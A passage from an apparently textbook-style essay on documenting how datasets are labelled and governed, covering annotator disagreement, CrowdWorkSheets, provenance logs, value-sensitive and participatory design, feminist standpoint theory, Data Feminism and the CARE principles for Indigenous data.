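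The right rule for handling disagreements between annotators depends on what the dataset is meant to capture. If the annotators' job is to apply a platform's written policy, a single label makes sense. If the dataset is supposed to capture how people's judgements differ, a single label discards some of that information. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, draws this distinction and finds that 48 datasets use a simple majority, 27 use extra annotators, eight settle disagreements in meetings and nine discard the disputed items. More than half of the datasets (78) don't report their annotators' demographics, so users could not reconstruct the separate results for each group.

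### What a reader needs in order to recover the label

Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, propose 25 questions for datasets labelled by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms. The questions cover the five things a reader would need to know to work out how the comment got its label:

- The exact instructions. Annotators may answer for themselves, or on behalf of the person they imagine reading the comment, and the wording influences which.
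- Who the annotators were and how the makers chose them. In one study that Díaz and colleagues cite, people with ties to Chicago neighbourhoods read gang-involved young people's tweets very differently from trained social-work students. Expertise can also mislead. Medical experts were more likely than laypeople to say that a text stated a medical fact when it didn't, because they already knew the fact.
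- What the work paid, and on what terms. Surveys have put crowdworkers' median pay at roughly $2 an hour, and clients can refuse to pay for work they reject. Workers, whose own accounts come later, therefore have reason to hurry and to guess what the client wants to hear.
- How much the annotators disagreed, and whether the disagreement followed any pattern.
- How the makers got from individual answers to the released labels.

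Díaz and colleagues answer their own questions for an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets, rated for toxicity on a four-point scale. Annotators earn $6.25 for a batch of 40 tweets that should take at most 15 minutes, or $25 an hour. Their agreement is low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Many demographic groups agree among themselves but differ from the majority, so the imaginary team treats the disagreement as information. It releases every answer with the annotator's broad demographic category and leaves users to combine the answers using any rule in the table above.

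The same example shows that a labelling rule can include steps taken before anyone votes. The team rejects annotators who don't rate certain tweets as toxic, and plants two more tweets with expected answers in every batch. The team's idea of toxicity therefore affects whose answers count. Because the document describes these checks, readers can see this and object.

Real datasets are starting to include some of these details. *GENDIS* (2026), a collection of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, reports pay rates and backgrounds for its nine annotators, three from each country. It also warns that researchers can't link disagreement to any demographic characteristic with panels this small. The same limit applies to the invented comment, where two people can't represent a whole group. From separate results, a user would learn only that there might be something to investigate.

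Fuller reporting is still uncommon. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to look for 26 such details in 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers often gave the number of items and how annotators were recruited, but tended to omit pay, training and how disagreements were resolved. Reporting has improved since 2018. When people read a sample of the papers to check the method, their agreement on what the papers reported was only 0.585, where 1 is perfect, so even reported details can be hard to identify.

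Some labels and scores now come from language models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to models that score other models' output. Documentation for labels made this way would need to include the model's version and the exact prompt instead of the annotators' backgrounds.

### Records kept by software

Written accounts of data processing are often vague. The datasheet that Gebru and colleagues wrote for a dataset of film reviews includes the sentence "Some additional unspecified automatic filtering was done." A program that logged each step as it ran could have recorded which filter was used.

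PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes such a history using three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as one version of a file. An activity uses entities and produces new ones. An agent is the person, organisation or program responsible for an activity. A log for the invented comment might look like this:

| Entities used | Activity | Agent | Entity produced |
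|---|---|---|---|
| The comment; instructions, version 3 | Judging, 6 May | Annotators 1 to 5 | Five judgements |
| Five judgements | Combining, 9 May, "offensive if mean ≥ 0.4" | Script, version 1.2 | Label: offensive |
| Label: offensive | Manual change, 12 May | Project manager | Label: not offensive |

With a log, a reader can trace a final label back to the five judgements and find that someone overruled the script. The film-review datasheet missed such a step, when Nathan changed eleven labels by hand. A log also records the exact threshold and the order of events for every item, which nobody would write out for a million comments. Anyone with the log and the judgements can rerun the second step with a different threshold and count how many labels change.

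The log doesn't record the reasons for the change on 12 May, the choice of 0.4, or the decision to ask about offensiveness. It also misses anything people do outside the software, such as correcting a copy of the file in a spreadsheet. Even a perfect log of the health algorithm would show only insurance payments being added up into a yearly total, which was then used as the training label. The word "need" might never appear, because people substituted cost for need when they decided what to predict. Only prose can explain why they did so, which alternatives they rejected, and what doubts they had.

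Detailed logs can also conflict with annotators' privacy. The imaginary team in *CrowdWorkSheets* deliberately keeps no link between individual annotators and their answers, so it could not fill in the agent column for the first step. Without that link, annotators also can't withdraw their answers later.

A log can extend beyond the dataset. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) describe a "decision–action lineage" that runs from the source data to a decision, the action taken and its effects. In a hospital, this could link each enrolment to a score and a doctor's decision, and so show how much the other data that Optum mentioned actually influenced enrolment.

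### What a datasheet asks about all this

A datasheet's three questions on processing cover little of this explicitly. The lack of a log is deliberate, since Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets to track provenance, but the other gaps are more of a problem.

| What the reader needs | Datasheet | CrowdWorkSheets | Software log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions | No specific question | Yes | Yes, if it stores the file |
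| Who the annotators were | Asks who collected the data | Yes | At most an identifier |
| Pay | Asks about people who collected the data | Yes | No |
| Disagreement | No specific question | Yes | Yes, if it keeps each judgement |
| Rule for combining answers | Part of a general request for a description | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| Why the label is a fair stand-in for the construct | No | No | No |

A careful dataset creator could record most of this information under a datasheet's general questions, but little in the form prompts them to. People who did not create the dataset can rarely supply it later. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version for people describing datasets they did not create, drops every question on processing and labelling because they most likely would not know the answers.

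The health algorithm's error falls under the last row. *CrowdWorkSheets* comes closest to covering it, with a question about the subjective aspects of the task, but its questions are written for labels made by annotators, and a label calculated from insurance claims has none. Gebru and colleagues point out that a datasheet may still contain enough information to reveal a lack of construct validity. Someone who read that the purpose was to find the patients with the greatest needs, and then that the label was total cost, might have noticed the mismatch. Readers would be more likely to notice such problems if datasheets included a direct question about what the label stands for, what evidence there is that it does, and for which people it might fail.

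## Value-sensitive design and participatory design

Even with a complete datasheet, the company that built the health algorithm would still have chosen the label. Two older traditions in computing deal with how people make such decisions. In value-sensitive design, designers study what the people affected care about, and in participatory design, those people help make the decisions.

### Three kinds of investigation

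Value-sensitive design dates from the 1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as what "a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition includes morning tea as well as privacy, but they focus on values with moral weight. Their method combines three kinds of investigation, which designers can repeat and carry out in any order.

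In the conceptual investigation, which is mostly desk work, designers list the direct and indirect stakeholders, work out how each group could benefit or be harmed, identify the values at stake, and define each precisely enough to tell whether a design respects it. In the empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys, experiments or measurements to learn how stakeholders understand these values and which they would prioritize. In the technical investigation, they study the technology, either by examining which values an existing system supports or by building a new system.

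An early project examined informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Drawing on American guidelines for research on human subjects, the team divided consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They compared successive versions of two web browsers against these criteria and found that in 1999, as in 1995, the browsers accepted every cookie by default. They then modified a third browser, Mozilla, to list each new cookie in a sidebar, with third-party cookies in red. Trials during this work showed that people who get too many requests for consent stop reading them and answer by rote, so the team added minimal distraction to its definition of consent as a sixth criterion.

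Indirect stakeholders are easier to overlook than direct ones. In one study, researchers showed live video of a public plaza on a large screen in an office to see whether a view of the outdoors would help people inside feel and work better. The office workers were direct stakeholders, while the people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders, who appeared on the screen without knowing it. The researchers therefore surveyed 750 of the people in the plaza and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, regardless of whether the images went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, or whether one person or millions would see them. The film reviewers whose posts became the polarity dataset were in a similar position to the people crossing the plaza.

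Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat a conflict between values as a constraint on the design rather than choose one value over the other. Some office video systems, for instance, blur the picture so that coworkers can see that somebody is at their desk but not what they are doing. Where no design serves both values, Friedman and colleagues recommend having the stakeholders discuss what they could accept.

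Values can also determine what goes into a dataset. UrbanSim is a program that forecasts how a city will grow under different policies. Its developers had committed to treating all modes of transport fairly, and some residents cared a great deal about being able to walk around their neighbourhood. Modelling walking requires a finer spatial scale than modelling driving. Choosing the coarser scale for convenience would have made walking hard to study, and nothing in the resulting data would have shown that this was a choice about values.

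### A guide for people who handle training data

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, used all three investigations of value-sensitive design to build a searchable guide for machine-learning engineers. An engineer who notices that a model performs worse for one demographic group might turn to a popular toolkit for a remedy and find options such as the "Mahalanobis distance" and the "disparate impact remover". The engineer may be well into applying one before discovering that it works only for exactly two groups.

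The guide's direct stakeholders are engineers, their managers and their teachers. Its indirect stakeholders include the people in the data and the people subject to trained models' decisions. Boyd prioritized protecting the indirect stakeholders but designed the guide for engineers, because they work early enough in the pipeline to prevent harm. This approach is called "designing up", after the anthropologist Laura Nader's advice that researchers should study powerful people as well as poor ones.

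For the conceptual investigation, Boyd read research on the harms of machine learning and held nine pilot interviews. A table of benefits and harms for ten stakeholder groups showed that the guide could lead engineers to take more account of the people in their data, but could also lead them to collect more sensitive information about those people to check for bias. Boyd chose usability, productivity, fairness and adaptability as the values the guide should support.

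The empirical investigation involved 23 people, including eight students. Participants had between a few months and 15 years of experience and had just taken part in Boyd's separate experiment on datasheets. Twelve answered questions about how they dealt with ethical problems at work. Eleven imagined discovering that a set of face photographs contained far more men than women and too few skin tones, and thought aloud while looking for a solution. Six searched an existing toolkit, and three reviewed a draft of the guide.

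Participants mainly wanted to know how a technique worked and whether it fitted their data. One spent seven minutes on a paper trying to work out whether its method applied before or after training. Another compared choosing a technique to cooking, where there is no point starting without the ingredients. Several also said they had trouble persuading managers to allow time for this work, and found it easier to argue for it on grounds of quality than of morality.

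In the technical investigation, Boyd designed the guide and hired a programmer to build it. Users can filter techniques by objective, stage of development, type of data, ethical concern and field of machine learning. Each technique's page lists its requirements and summarises its procedure, an idea that came from the cooking comparison.

Two engineers and two researchers in technology ethics then commented on the guide, and Boyd made four changes. Three let users see the number of results, see which filters were active, and clear all filters with one click. The fourth replaced tick boxes with buttons that allow only one choice per filter, so an engineer can filter for techniques that reduce discrimination or techniques that protect privacy, but not for techniques that do both, even though Boyd's own table had identified the conflict between these goals.

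All four changes concern ease of use. Nobody measured whether engineers who had the guide chose better remedies, or whether any dataset improved. Engineers shaped the guide directly, but Boyd learned about the people it was meant to protect, those in the data, only from published research. Boyd thought their interests were too varied to specify across uses as different as music recommendation and policing, and aimed to reduce the risk of harm in general.

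Boyd acknowledges that a guide won't solve bias, much of which comes from the society that produced the data. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, also stress a duty to remedy the social origins of bias as well as the bias in software. The engineers' trouble with managers is a more immediate obstacle, and better information about techniques only partly addresses it. Boyd recommends that employers make ethical work part of the job and assure engineers that they won't be fired for raising concerns.

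### Objections to the method

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value-sensitive design lacks a basis for deciding whose values count. In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) summarise the criticism that the method gives little guidance on identifying stakeholders and commits to no ethical theory. Designers who survey people's values then risk treating what people care about as if it settled what the designers ought to do.

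For the offensive comment discussed earlier, interviews would establish that the two annotators from the targeted group found it offensive and the other three didn't. But the designers couldn't determine from any number of further interviews whether the injury to two people should outweigh the opinion of three.

Friedman and colleagues accept that facts about people don't entail conclusions about what is right. They advise giving priority to indirect stakeholders whom a system affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. This helps designers list the stakeholders to consider, but it gives no guidance for when a small group with a lot at stake disagrees with a large group with little at stake.

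UrbanSim's developers separated the values they would build into the program (fairness, accountability and democracy) from the values residents might hold, such as property rights or open space. To avoid favouring any of the residents' values in advance, they let residents choose the indicators that mattered to them and compare policies on that basis. Putting democracy above the residents' other values was also a moral decision, but the developers made it openly, so critics know what to dispute.

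In a later book, Friedman and David Hendry defend the method's lack of an ethical theory by arguing that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement" anyway. Designers can supply a theory that suits their project, as the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe did when she used the ethics of care to design healthcare robots. This is a fair defence of the method's flexibility, but it means accepting most of the objection, because two teams could follow the method faithfully with different theories and produce opposite designs.

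Another dispute is whether some values are universal. Friedman, Kahn and Borning held, based on psychological evidence, that certain values are universal, although cultures express them differently. For example, Inuit families in an igloo have no separate rooms but have conventions that preserve some privacy. In 2012 Borning and Michael Muller proposed that the method temper this claim and put its lists of values in context. Friedman and Hendry later declined to give a definitive answer.

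Whether values are universal matters little in practice for data work, because everybody may value privacy and still disagree about whether a public post belongs in a dataset. A more practical danger is that designers can start from a ready-made list of values and find the ones already on it. Cociancig and Heuer examined 37 studies that applied value-sensitive design to AI and found that, for most values, the source was more often the literature or the researchers than stakeholders. Autonomy appeared in 17 studies and privacy in 15. Universal usability, which is on the standard list, appeared in none.

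Critics also say that researchers tend to stop before working on the technology. Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, examined 219 papers from 1996 to 2016. Of these, 106 carried out none of the three investigations and 63 only worked out what various values meant. Seventeen developed technology using all three, and only four of those reported going back to an earlier investigation, as the cookie team had. Three described a method of identifying stakeholders that others could repeat. In a 2023 review, Anne Gerdes and Tove Faber Frandsen similarly concluded that researchers neglect the technical stage.

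The figures for AI look better in Cociancig and Heuer's review, where 21 of the 37 studies included all three investigations, although only one reported repeating any of them. The two counts are not really comparable, because Winkler and Spiekermann counted projects that developed something, whereas Cociancig and Heuer also accepted deriving design requirements on paper as a technical investigation. Many of the 63 earlier papers may also never have aimed to build anything, in which case it is a little unfair to say they stopped early.

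The quality of the technical work is a more serious concern. Cociancig and Heuer found that researchers often "translate" a value into requirements without explaining how, and that another team could have translated it differently. This is the same step as operationalising a construct, so it needs the same justification. Requiring a model to be equally accurate for men and women is one possible rule for "fairness", just as total cost was one possible rule for "need".

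One of the 17 projects used a more structured technique called "value dams and flows", in which designers drop any feature that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose and favour features that many want. This gives some protection to the two annotators from the targeted group, because their strong objection could rule out a feature even though there are only two of them. However, the designers still decide how many objections are enough. Northeastern University's *Three Modes of Investigation* recommends including representatives of the main stakeholder groups in the analysis of values, partly for legitimacy and partly because designers may mistake their own perspective for everyone's.

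### Participatory design and the ladder of participation

Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when trade unions wanted a say in how employers introduced computers. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, describe it as a political stance as well as a method, because its supporters wanted to make design democratic and believed that workers knew things about their jobs that designers didn't.

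In Norway, the Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study the systems its members would soon use. By the mid-1970s, Norwegian unions had won agreements that gave workers the right to be informed about new systems and to elect shop stewards who specialised in them. In the 1980s, the UTOPIA project, a collaboration with Nordic graphic workers' unions, had newspaper workers try out page layout on mock-ups before the software existed.

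Later designers copied the mock-ups most readily. The agreements were at least as important, because a worker who disliked a proposed system could appeal to a union and a contract. People whose data ends up in a dataset seldom have a union or a contract to appeal to. For example, the 312 film reviewers in the polarity dataset had no common employer and probably didn't know that the dataset existed.

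Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, published the best-known way of grading participation in 1969. Her "ladder" has eight rungs, and they translate easily to a project that collects data about a community:

1. Manipulation: the organisers appoint residents to a powerless committee to gain their endorsement.
2. Therapy: they treat residents' objections as a fault in the residents.
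3. Informing: they tell residents what they have decided.
4. Consultation: they ask for opinions and remain free to ignore them.
5. Placation: a few residents join the committee, where others can outvote them.
6. Partnership: residents and organisers share decisions under agreed rules.
7. Delegated power: residents have the final say over part of the project.
8. Citizen control: residents run it.

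Arnstein classed manipulation and therapy as non-participation; informing, consultation and placation as tokenism; and partnership, delegated power and citizen control as "citizen power". Her test is whether participants can affect the outcome. Cooper and Zafiroglu cite reviews that applied her ladder of participation to machine learning and found that participation tended towards informing and consulting.

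Participants don't always want a higher rung on the ladder, since someone might sensibly prefer a day of paid consultation to years of committee work. A single rung also can't describe a project in which people control one decision but have no influence over the next. This is likely to be common in data pipelines, which involve many separate decisions.

### What participants could decide

Participants could hold power at any point from the choice of problem to the withdrawal of the data.

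| Point in the pipeline | What participants could decide |
|---|---|
| Choice of problem | What the data is for, and whether anyone should collect it at all |
| What to record | What one row stands for, and which categories exist |
| Collection | Whom to approach, how to ask for consent, what to leave out |
| Cleaning | Which records count as errors or duplicates |
| Labelling | The instructions, who the annotators are, the rule for combining their answers |
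| Release | Who may have the data, and on what terms |
| Use | Which uses to forbid, and who checks |
| Withdrawal | When a person's record, or the whole dataset, has to go |

The choice of problem matters most, because it is the only point where participants can refuse before anyone has spent much money. Later decisions rest on its assumptions. Patients who joined the health algorithm project at the data collection stage might have had little to say about insurance claims. If the developers had asked them what "need" meant, they could have pointed out that someone who can't get to a doctor has low medical costs, however much care they need. Annotators who arrive once the categories exist can say that a comment fits none of them, but by then changing the categories may mean paying to relabel everything.

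Cleaning data involves technical work and also judgements that outsiders could contest. In the health data, a record showing several serious illnesses and almost no bills might look like an error. A patient who had gone without treatment could explain why the record is correct and important.

Withdrawal comes last, but the obstacles to it are a reason to negotiate its terms before collection starts. Somebody has to be able to find a person's record, know who has downloaded a copy and have the right to make them delete it. Deleting a record also doesn't change a model already trained on it. Control over withdrawal is closer to accountability than the other powers in the table because people can use it after seeing how the data's makers behaved, and in Bovens's scheme it would be a consequence.

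Before participatory work can begin, someone has to choose the participants. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed 18 "participation brokers", people who recruit participants for machine-learning projects and turn their contributions into something engineers can use. The brokers usually prioritised a system's intended users, such as doctors, and relied heavily on organisations they already knew. They often found it harder to involve indirect stakeholders, such as the patients whom a diagnostic tool would affect. They also struggled to fit what participants told them into the structured formats that machine learning requires. Such formats can record that a participant finds a comment offensive, but have no field for the view that the project should not exist.

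### Work, consultation and justice

People can contribute a great deal to a dataset without deciding anything about it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguish three forms of participation:

- Participation as work. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures that was central to the development of image recognition, depended on photographers who put their pictures online and on crowdworkers who labelled them. Web users who identify traffic lights to prove that they are human also do such work, usually without pay and often without knowing it.
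- Participation as consultation. Designers ask people for their views in short, occasional exercises, such as a workshop. Some cities require workshops before they grant planning permission, and the experts who hold them may take no notice of what they hear.
- Participation as justice. Designers and communities form long-term partnerships, based on trust and mutual benefit, in which they design together.

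Participation-washing means presenting work or consultation as if it were shared power. Sloane and colleagues argue that machine learning is especially prone to it because companies profit most from products they can take into new places at little extra cost. Participation doesn't get cheaper as a company expands, because the people in each new place are different. A firm that consulted Chicago residents about a moderation tool would have to consult again in Nairobi, or sell the tool there based on advice from Chicago.

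They recommend asking for consent from people who now do work without knowing it, letting them opt out, and offering to pay them. Consultation should suit its setting, and partnerships should be genuine and lasting. They also propose a public database of design failures, including failures of participation.

Suppose a company hires members of a group that online abuse often targets, pays them $25 an hour to label comments, and advertises the dataset as "community-led". The pay is good for this kind of work, and the annotators' experience may well improve the data. But the company wrote the instructions and chose to combine answers by majority vote, so three other annotators can outvote two from the group. The "community-led" label is false because the group's members participated only as workers.

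Now suppose the company first holds a workshop, where the group asks it to publish each group's answers separately. If the company is free to decline, this is consultation, even if it accepts. The process would come closer to justice if an organisation representing the group had an advance agreement with the company to choose the rule, and could block the dataset's release if the company used a different one. In all these versions, what the process should be called depends on who has the authority to choose the rule.

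The example also shows a problem with the three categories. "Justice" combines several things, including trust, a long relationship and control over decisions, and a project can have some of these without the others. A company could meet the same community organisation every month for ten years without letting it make any decisions. Sloane and colleagues also suspect that just design may be close to impossible in a profit-driven company. If so, almost any company that claimed it would be participation-washing, and that term would no longer distinguish better projects from worse ones. It seems more useful to ask which decisions the participants could make and whether the organisers could overrule them, and a datasheet could easily include the answers.

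Less ambitious projects can be defended on the grounds that people with no formal power can still change what happens. Web users who tried the modified browser led its designers to revise their definition of consent, and one engineer's remark about ingredients and procedure shaped every page of Boyd's guide, although neither the users nor the engineer had a vote. However, both suggestions helped the designers do what they already wanted, so these cases are weak evidence that designers would follow advice that would cost money or stop a project.

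To estimate how much a limited concession could achieve, suppose again that the targeted group makes up a tenth of the workforce, and that all its members, and nobody else, find a certain kind of comment offensive. The company randomly assigns five annotators to each comment. After a workshop, it agrees to reserve exactly two of the five places for the group, and makes no other concession. The table gives the share of these comments that end up labeled "offensive".

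| Rule | Random assignment | Two places reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive if at least 40 per cent say so | 8% | 100% |
| Majority vote | 1% | 0% |

Under the 40 per cent rule, one change to recruitment greatly changes the dataset without giving the group control over anything. Under majority vote, the same change is slightly harmful, because two members can never outvote the other three, while a random panel would occasionally include three members of the group. So participants who negotiate only about recruitment can't know what they have gained unless they also know the rule.

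They would also need some assurance that the company will keep its promise. The company could drop the reserved places from the next round of labelling, or change the rule, without telling anyone. The Norwegian unions dealt with a similar problem by getting their members' rights written into an agreement with employers.

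## Feminist and justice-based arguments about data

Supporters of participatory design argued that workers knew things designers did not. Feminist philosophers of science argued more broadly that what people can know depends partly on their place in society, and that research improves when researchers take this into account. Most feminist work on data relies on some version of this argument.

1. People always produce knowledge from some position, with particular bodies, instruments, jobs and interests.
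2. If everyone in a research community shares an assumption, the usual checks don't detect it, and it passes for neutrality.
3. The lives of people whom a social arrangement disadvantages are a better place to start asking questions about that arrangement.
4. So researchers who examine their own position, starting from those lives, get less distorted results than researchers who claim not to have a position.

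### Knowledge from somewhere

Donna Haraway, a historian and theorist of science, discusses the first premise in *Situated Knowledges* (1988). She uses vision as the model for knowledge. Eyes, microscopes and satellites each pick up some things and miss others. Haraway calls the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick", and objects to it partly because nobody can be held accountable for a view that has no location. Situated knowledges are partial accounts whose makers can be asked where they were looking from. FiveThirtyEight's map of Nigeria showed what newsrooms had reported and a program had matched to a place, although it looked like a view from above.

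*Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, by the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993), describes a mechanism for the second premise. Repeating an experiment with different teams reveals one team's bias, because the others get different results, but it doesn't reveal a bias that all the teams share. The actuaries who compared ten health algorithms by how well each predicted cost faced this problem. Harding adds that the rules of scientific method mostly cover testing hypotheses. They give much less guidance on choosing the problem and defining the concepts, and cost replaced need at that stage.

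The third premise is the most disputed. Harding illustrates it with the work of the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women did most of the cleaning, cooking and caring for children and the sick, which left men in the ruling groups free for abstract work. The better the women did these tasks, the less those men saw them as work, and theories of labour left them out. A researcher who starts from those women's daily lives will ask why this work falls to them and what would happen to the economy without it.

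Harding limits this claim in a way that critics often miss. The questions come from disadvantaged people's lives, but the answers may lie elsewhere, for example in policy makers' decisions. Anyone can also start from those lives. Hegel, whose account of masters and slaves began this line of thought, was not a slave. Haraway also warns against claiming to see from less powerful people's position or romanticising their views, which need critical examination like anyone else's.

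Harding calls the conclusion "strong objectivity". She argues that researchers should study their own community as critically as they study their subject, and do so from the perspective of people whom that community has pushed aside. People often reduce this to the advice that researchers should state their position. A datasheet could record that five American engineers wrote the labelling instructions, which would be useful, but readers still wouldn't know what the engineers had overlooked.

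Harding and Haraway both reject the objection that this leads to relativism, the view that no account can be called better than another because every account comes from some position. Harding grants that people hold different beliefs but denies that all of them are equally true. The claim that the earth is flat conflicts with the claim that it is round, whoever makes them. For Haraway, relativism is a second god trick, because the relativist claims to be everywhere equally and so avoids answering for any particular view. The philosopher Quill Kukla (2008) suggests a definition of objectivity that fits both replies, "epistemic accountability to the real".

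These replies deal with relativism, but they don't establish the third premise, which is partly a claim about what has happened in research. Harding argues that values which advance democracy have systematically produced less distorted beliefs, and points to feminist research that exposed sexist errors in biology and the social sciences. Showing that the effect is systematic would also require counting the politically motivated research that went wrong. Haraway makes a related complaint, that Harding should have remembered that social and scientific revolutions "have not always been liberatory". In a later chapter, *Objectivity for sciences from below*, Harding (2015) writes that strong objectivity is needed when a research community lacks diversity and is cut off from democratic movements. This conditional claim is easier to defend, and the condition probably holds for many of the teams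 that make datasets.

### Whether analysts should take sides

If data work always involves a position, perhaps data scientists should choose theirs openly. Green (2018) argues for this in *Data Science as Political Action*, which examines the replies data scientists give when challenged about politics, such as "I'm just an engineer" or that taking political stances isn't their job. Green borrows a definition of politics as "who gets what, when, how". By that definition, people who build systems that influence hiring or police patrols already take part in politics, and those who decline to take a stance in effect support the existing arrangements.

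Green doesn't think better design is enough, because even a perfectly accurate and fair risk score for criminal defendants could make an unjust practice look legitimate and delay larger reforms. Green also has little faith in codes of ethics, which tend to be vague and are not enforced. In one small experiment the essay cites, showing software engineers their profession's code did not change their behaviour. Green wants data scientists to debate their political aims openly, direct their methods against oppression and work with communities, but doesn't expect them all to share the same politics.

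There is a reasonable case for keeping analysis and advocacy apart. An analyst who hopes to find injustice may stop checking for errors after finding it. Readers with different politics then have less reason to trust the figures, although they may be the ones who most need persuading. Data scientists also have no mandate to settle political disputes for everyone. On this view, values may influence which questions an analyst asks but should not influence the answers.

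Harding considers a similar proposal, which keeps value-neutrality as the goal and extends scientific method to the choice of problems. She rejects it because it implies that ideas can be independent of their historical setting and makes true beliefs seem to have no social causes. Neither reason seems decisive, since value-neutrality may be worth aiming at even if nobody can reach it.

The health algorithm case supports some separation between the values that prompt a question and the evidence that answers it. Concern about racial inequality is a good reason to ask whether Black and White patients with the same score are equally ill. But medical records provided the answer, and the manufacturer found the same pattern even though it had good reason to dispute it. Harding could accept all of this, since strong objectivity still requires researchers to distinguish how they want the world to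 be from how it is.

The separation is much harder to maintain when choosing a label, because a label is part of both the question and the answer. Statistics can show how using illness instead of cost as the label changes who gets into a care programme, but Green is right that someone has to make a political decision about what the programme is for. It is better if readers can see who made that decision.

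### Seven principles, and perhaps nine

In *Data Feminism*, Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein (2020) turned these ideas into seven principles for people who work with data. The principles draw mainly on intersectional feminism, which was developed largely by Black feminists in the United States. Intersectional feminism holds that sexism, racism and other forms of oppression combine, so studying each separately misses part of what happens. Comparing women with men in a dataset, and then Black people with White people, can hide a problem that affects only Black women.

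*Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) restates the principles for AI research. One of its examples is the software landlords use to screen tenants, which relies on eviction, arrest and credit records. Klein and D'Ignazio discuss this software in connection with power, and the table applies the example to the other principles.

| Principle | What it could change in a tenant-screening project |
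|---|---|
| Examine power | The team asks who benefits. Landlords can look up tenants, but tenants can't look up a landlord's evictions or neglected repairs. |
| Challenge power | The team collects the missing records about landlords and gives them to tenants. |
| Elevate emotion and embodiment | Tenants' own accounts of eviction count as evidence alongside court records. |
| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | The team replaces "evicted: yes or no" with categories that separate a dropped case from a removal, and doesn't guess anyone's gender. |
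| Embrace pluralism | Tenants help to define the problem before anyone builds software. |
| Consider context | The documentation explains how courts publish the records and why some groups appear in them more often. |
| Make labour visible | The team credits and properly pays the people who copied, cleaned and labelled the records. |

The last two principles overlap with a datasheet's questions about collection and pay. The first two could lead a team to abandon the original project and build a dataset about landlords instead. No datasheet question would do that, because a datasheet describes a dataset that someone has already decided to make.

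The principle about emotion and embodiment is the least familiar. Klein and D'Ignazio argue that researchers have treated reason and emotion as opposites and undervalued personal experience. Their example is Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist who used her own face to demonstrate the poor accuracy of facial recognition software. One person's experience can reveal a fault and show why it matters, but measuring how common the fault is requires testing many faces. This fits Harding's view that experience is a better source of questions than of answers.

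In 2024, Klein and D'Ignazio suggested two more principles, which they call potential ones. The first concerns environmental impact. They cite a report that Google used 5.6 billion gallons of water in a year, 20 per cent more than the year before, and argue that the resulting harm falls mainly on people in poorer countries who benefit least. A data project could begin by publishing its energy and water use, which the datasheet's questions no longer cover.

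The other potential principle is consent. Klein and D'Ignazio start from a definition used by Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organisation, in which consent is freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. The film reviewers in the polarity dataset gave no consent of this kind. Some feminists find the definition too focused on the individual, and it fits data badly, because a person who shares a DNA sample also reveals something about their relatives. Klein and D'Ignazio therefore propose some form of collective consent, but they don't explain how a group would give it or what would happen to members who disagreed.

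### Who leads, and who speaks for a community

*Data Feminism* largely advises people who already work with data, while supporters of design justice want to change who is in charge. The Design Justice Network grew out of a workshop at a 2015 media conference in Detroit, its founders wrote in AIGA Eye on Design. Under the network's ten principles, designers act as facilitators rather than experts, the effect on a community matters more than the designer's intentions, and the community leads and controls the outcome. The tenth principle is to look first for what already works locally, so a tenants' association with a reliable list of bad landlords might not need a new dataset.

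The network also holds that everyone is an expert based on their own lived experience. That goes further than Harding does, and the difference matters when experience and records conflict. Suppose that tenants are sure one landlord evicts more people than any other, but court records show an average number. Harding's approach would be to investigate, because the records may omit tenants who left after a threat, or the tenants may be wrong. A project that simply defers to either source can't discover that the source is wrong or incomplete.

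Community control also requires a way to decide who speaks for the community, because members may disagree and organisers can choose members who share their own views. The network's ten principles don't include a procedure for this.

The CARE principles come closest to an answer, though only for Indigenous peoples. Indigenous and allied researchers drafted them at a 2018 workshop in Botswana, as Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, recount. They were responding to the open-data movement, whose FAIR principles say that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance objects that FAIR ignores history and differences in power. The four CARE principles, summarised in Sunawi's *CARE Principles*, a short online guide, are meant to complement it:

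- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them.
- Authority to control: they have the right to govern how others collect, access and use it.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data should build respectful relationships and support self-determination.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage.

Carroll and colleagues define Indigenous data to include data about lands and resources as well as about people. They also distinguish rights-holders from stakeholders. Indigenous peoples and their nations hold rights that the United Nations recognises, whereas an Indigenous charity or health organisation is a stakeholder without sovereignty of its own. A researcher therefore can't present a sympathetic charity's agreement as the nation's. The distinction doesn't protect individuals who disagree with their nation's government,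 but it does let them know which body made the decision.

The UK Data Service presents CARE as relevant beyond Indigenous data. Benefit, responsibility and ethics apply easily to other groups. Authority to control is harder to transfer because it depends on a body with the right to exercise it, and most people whose posts end up in training data have no such body.

### Collect the missing data, or refuse

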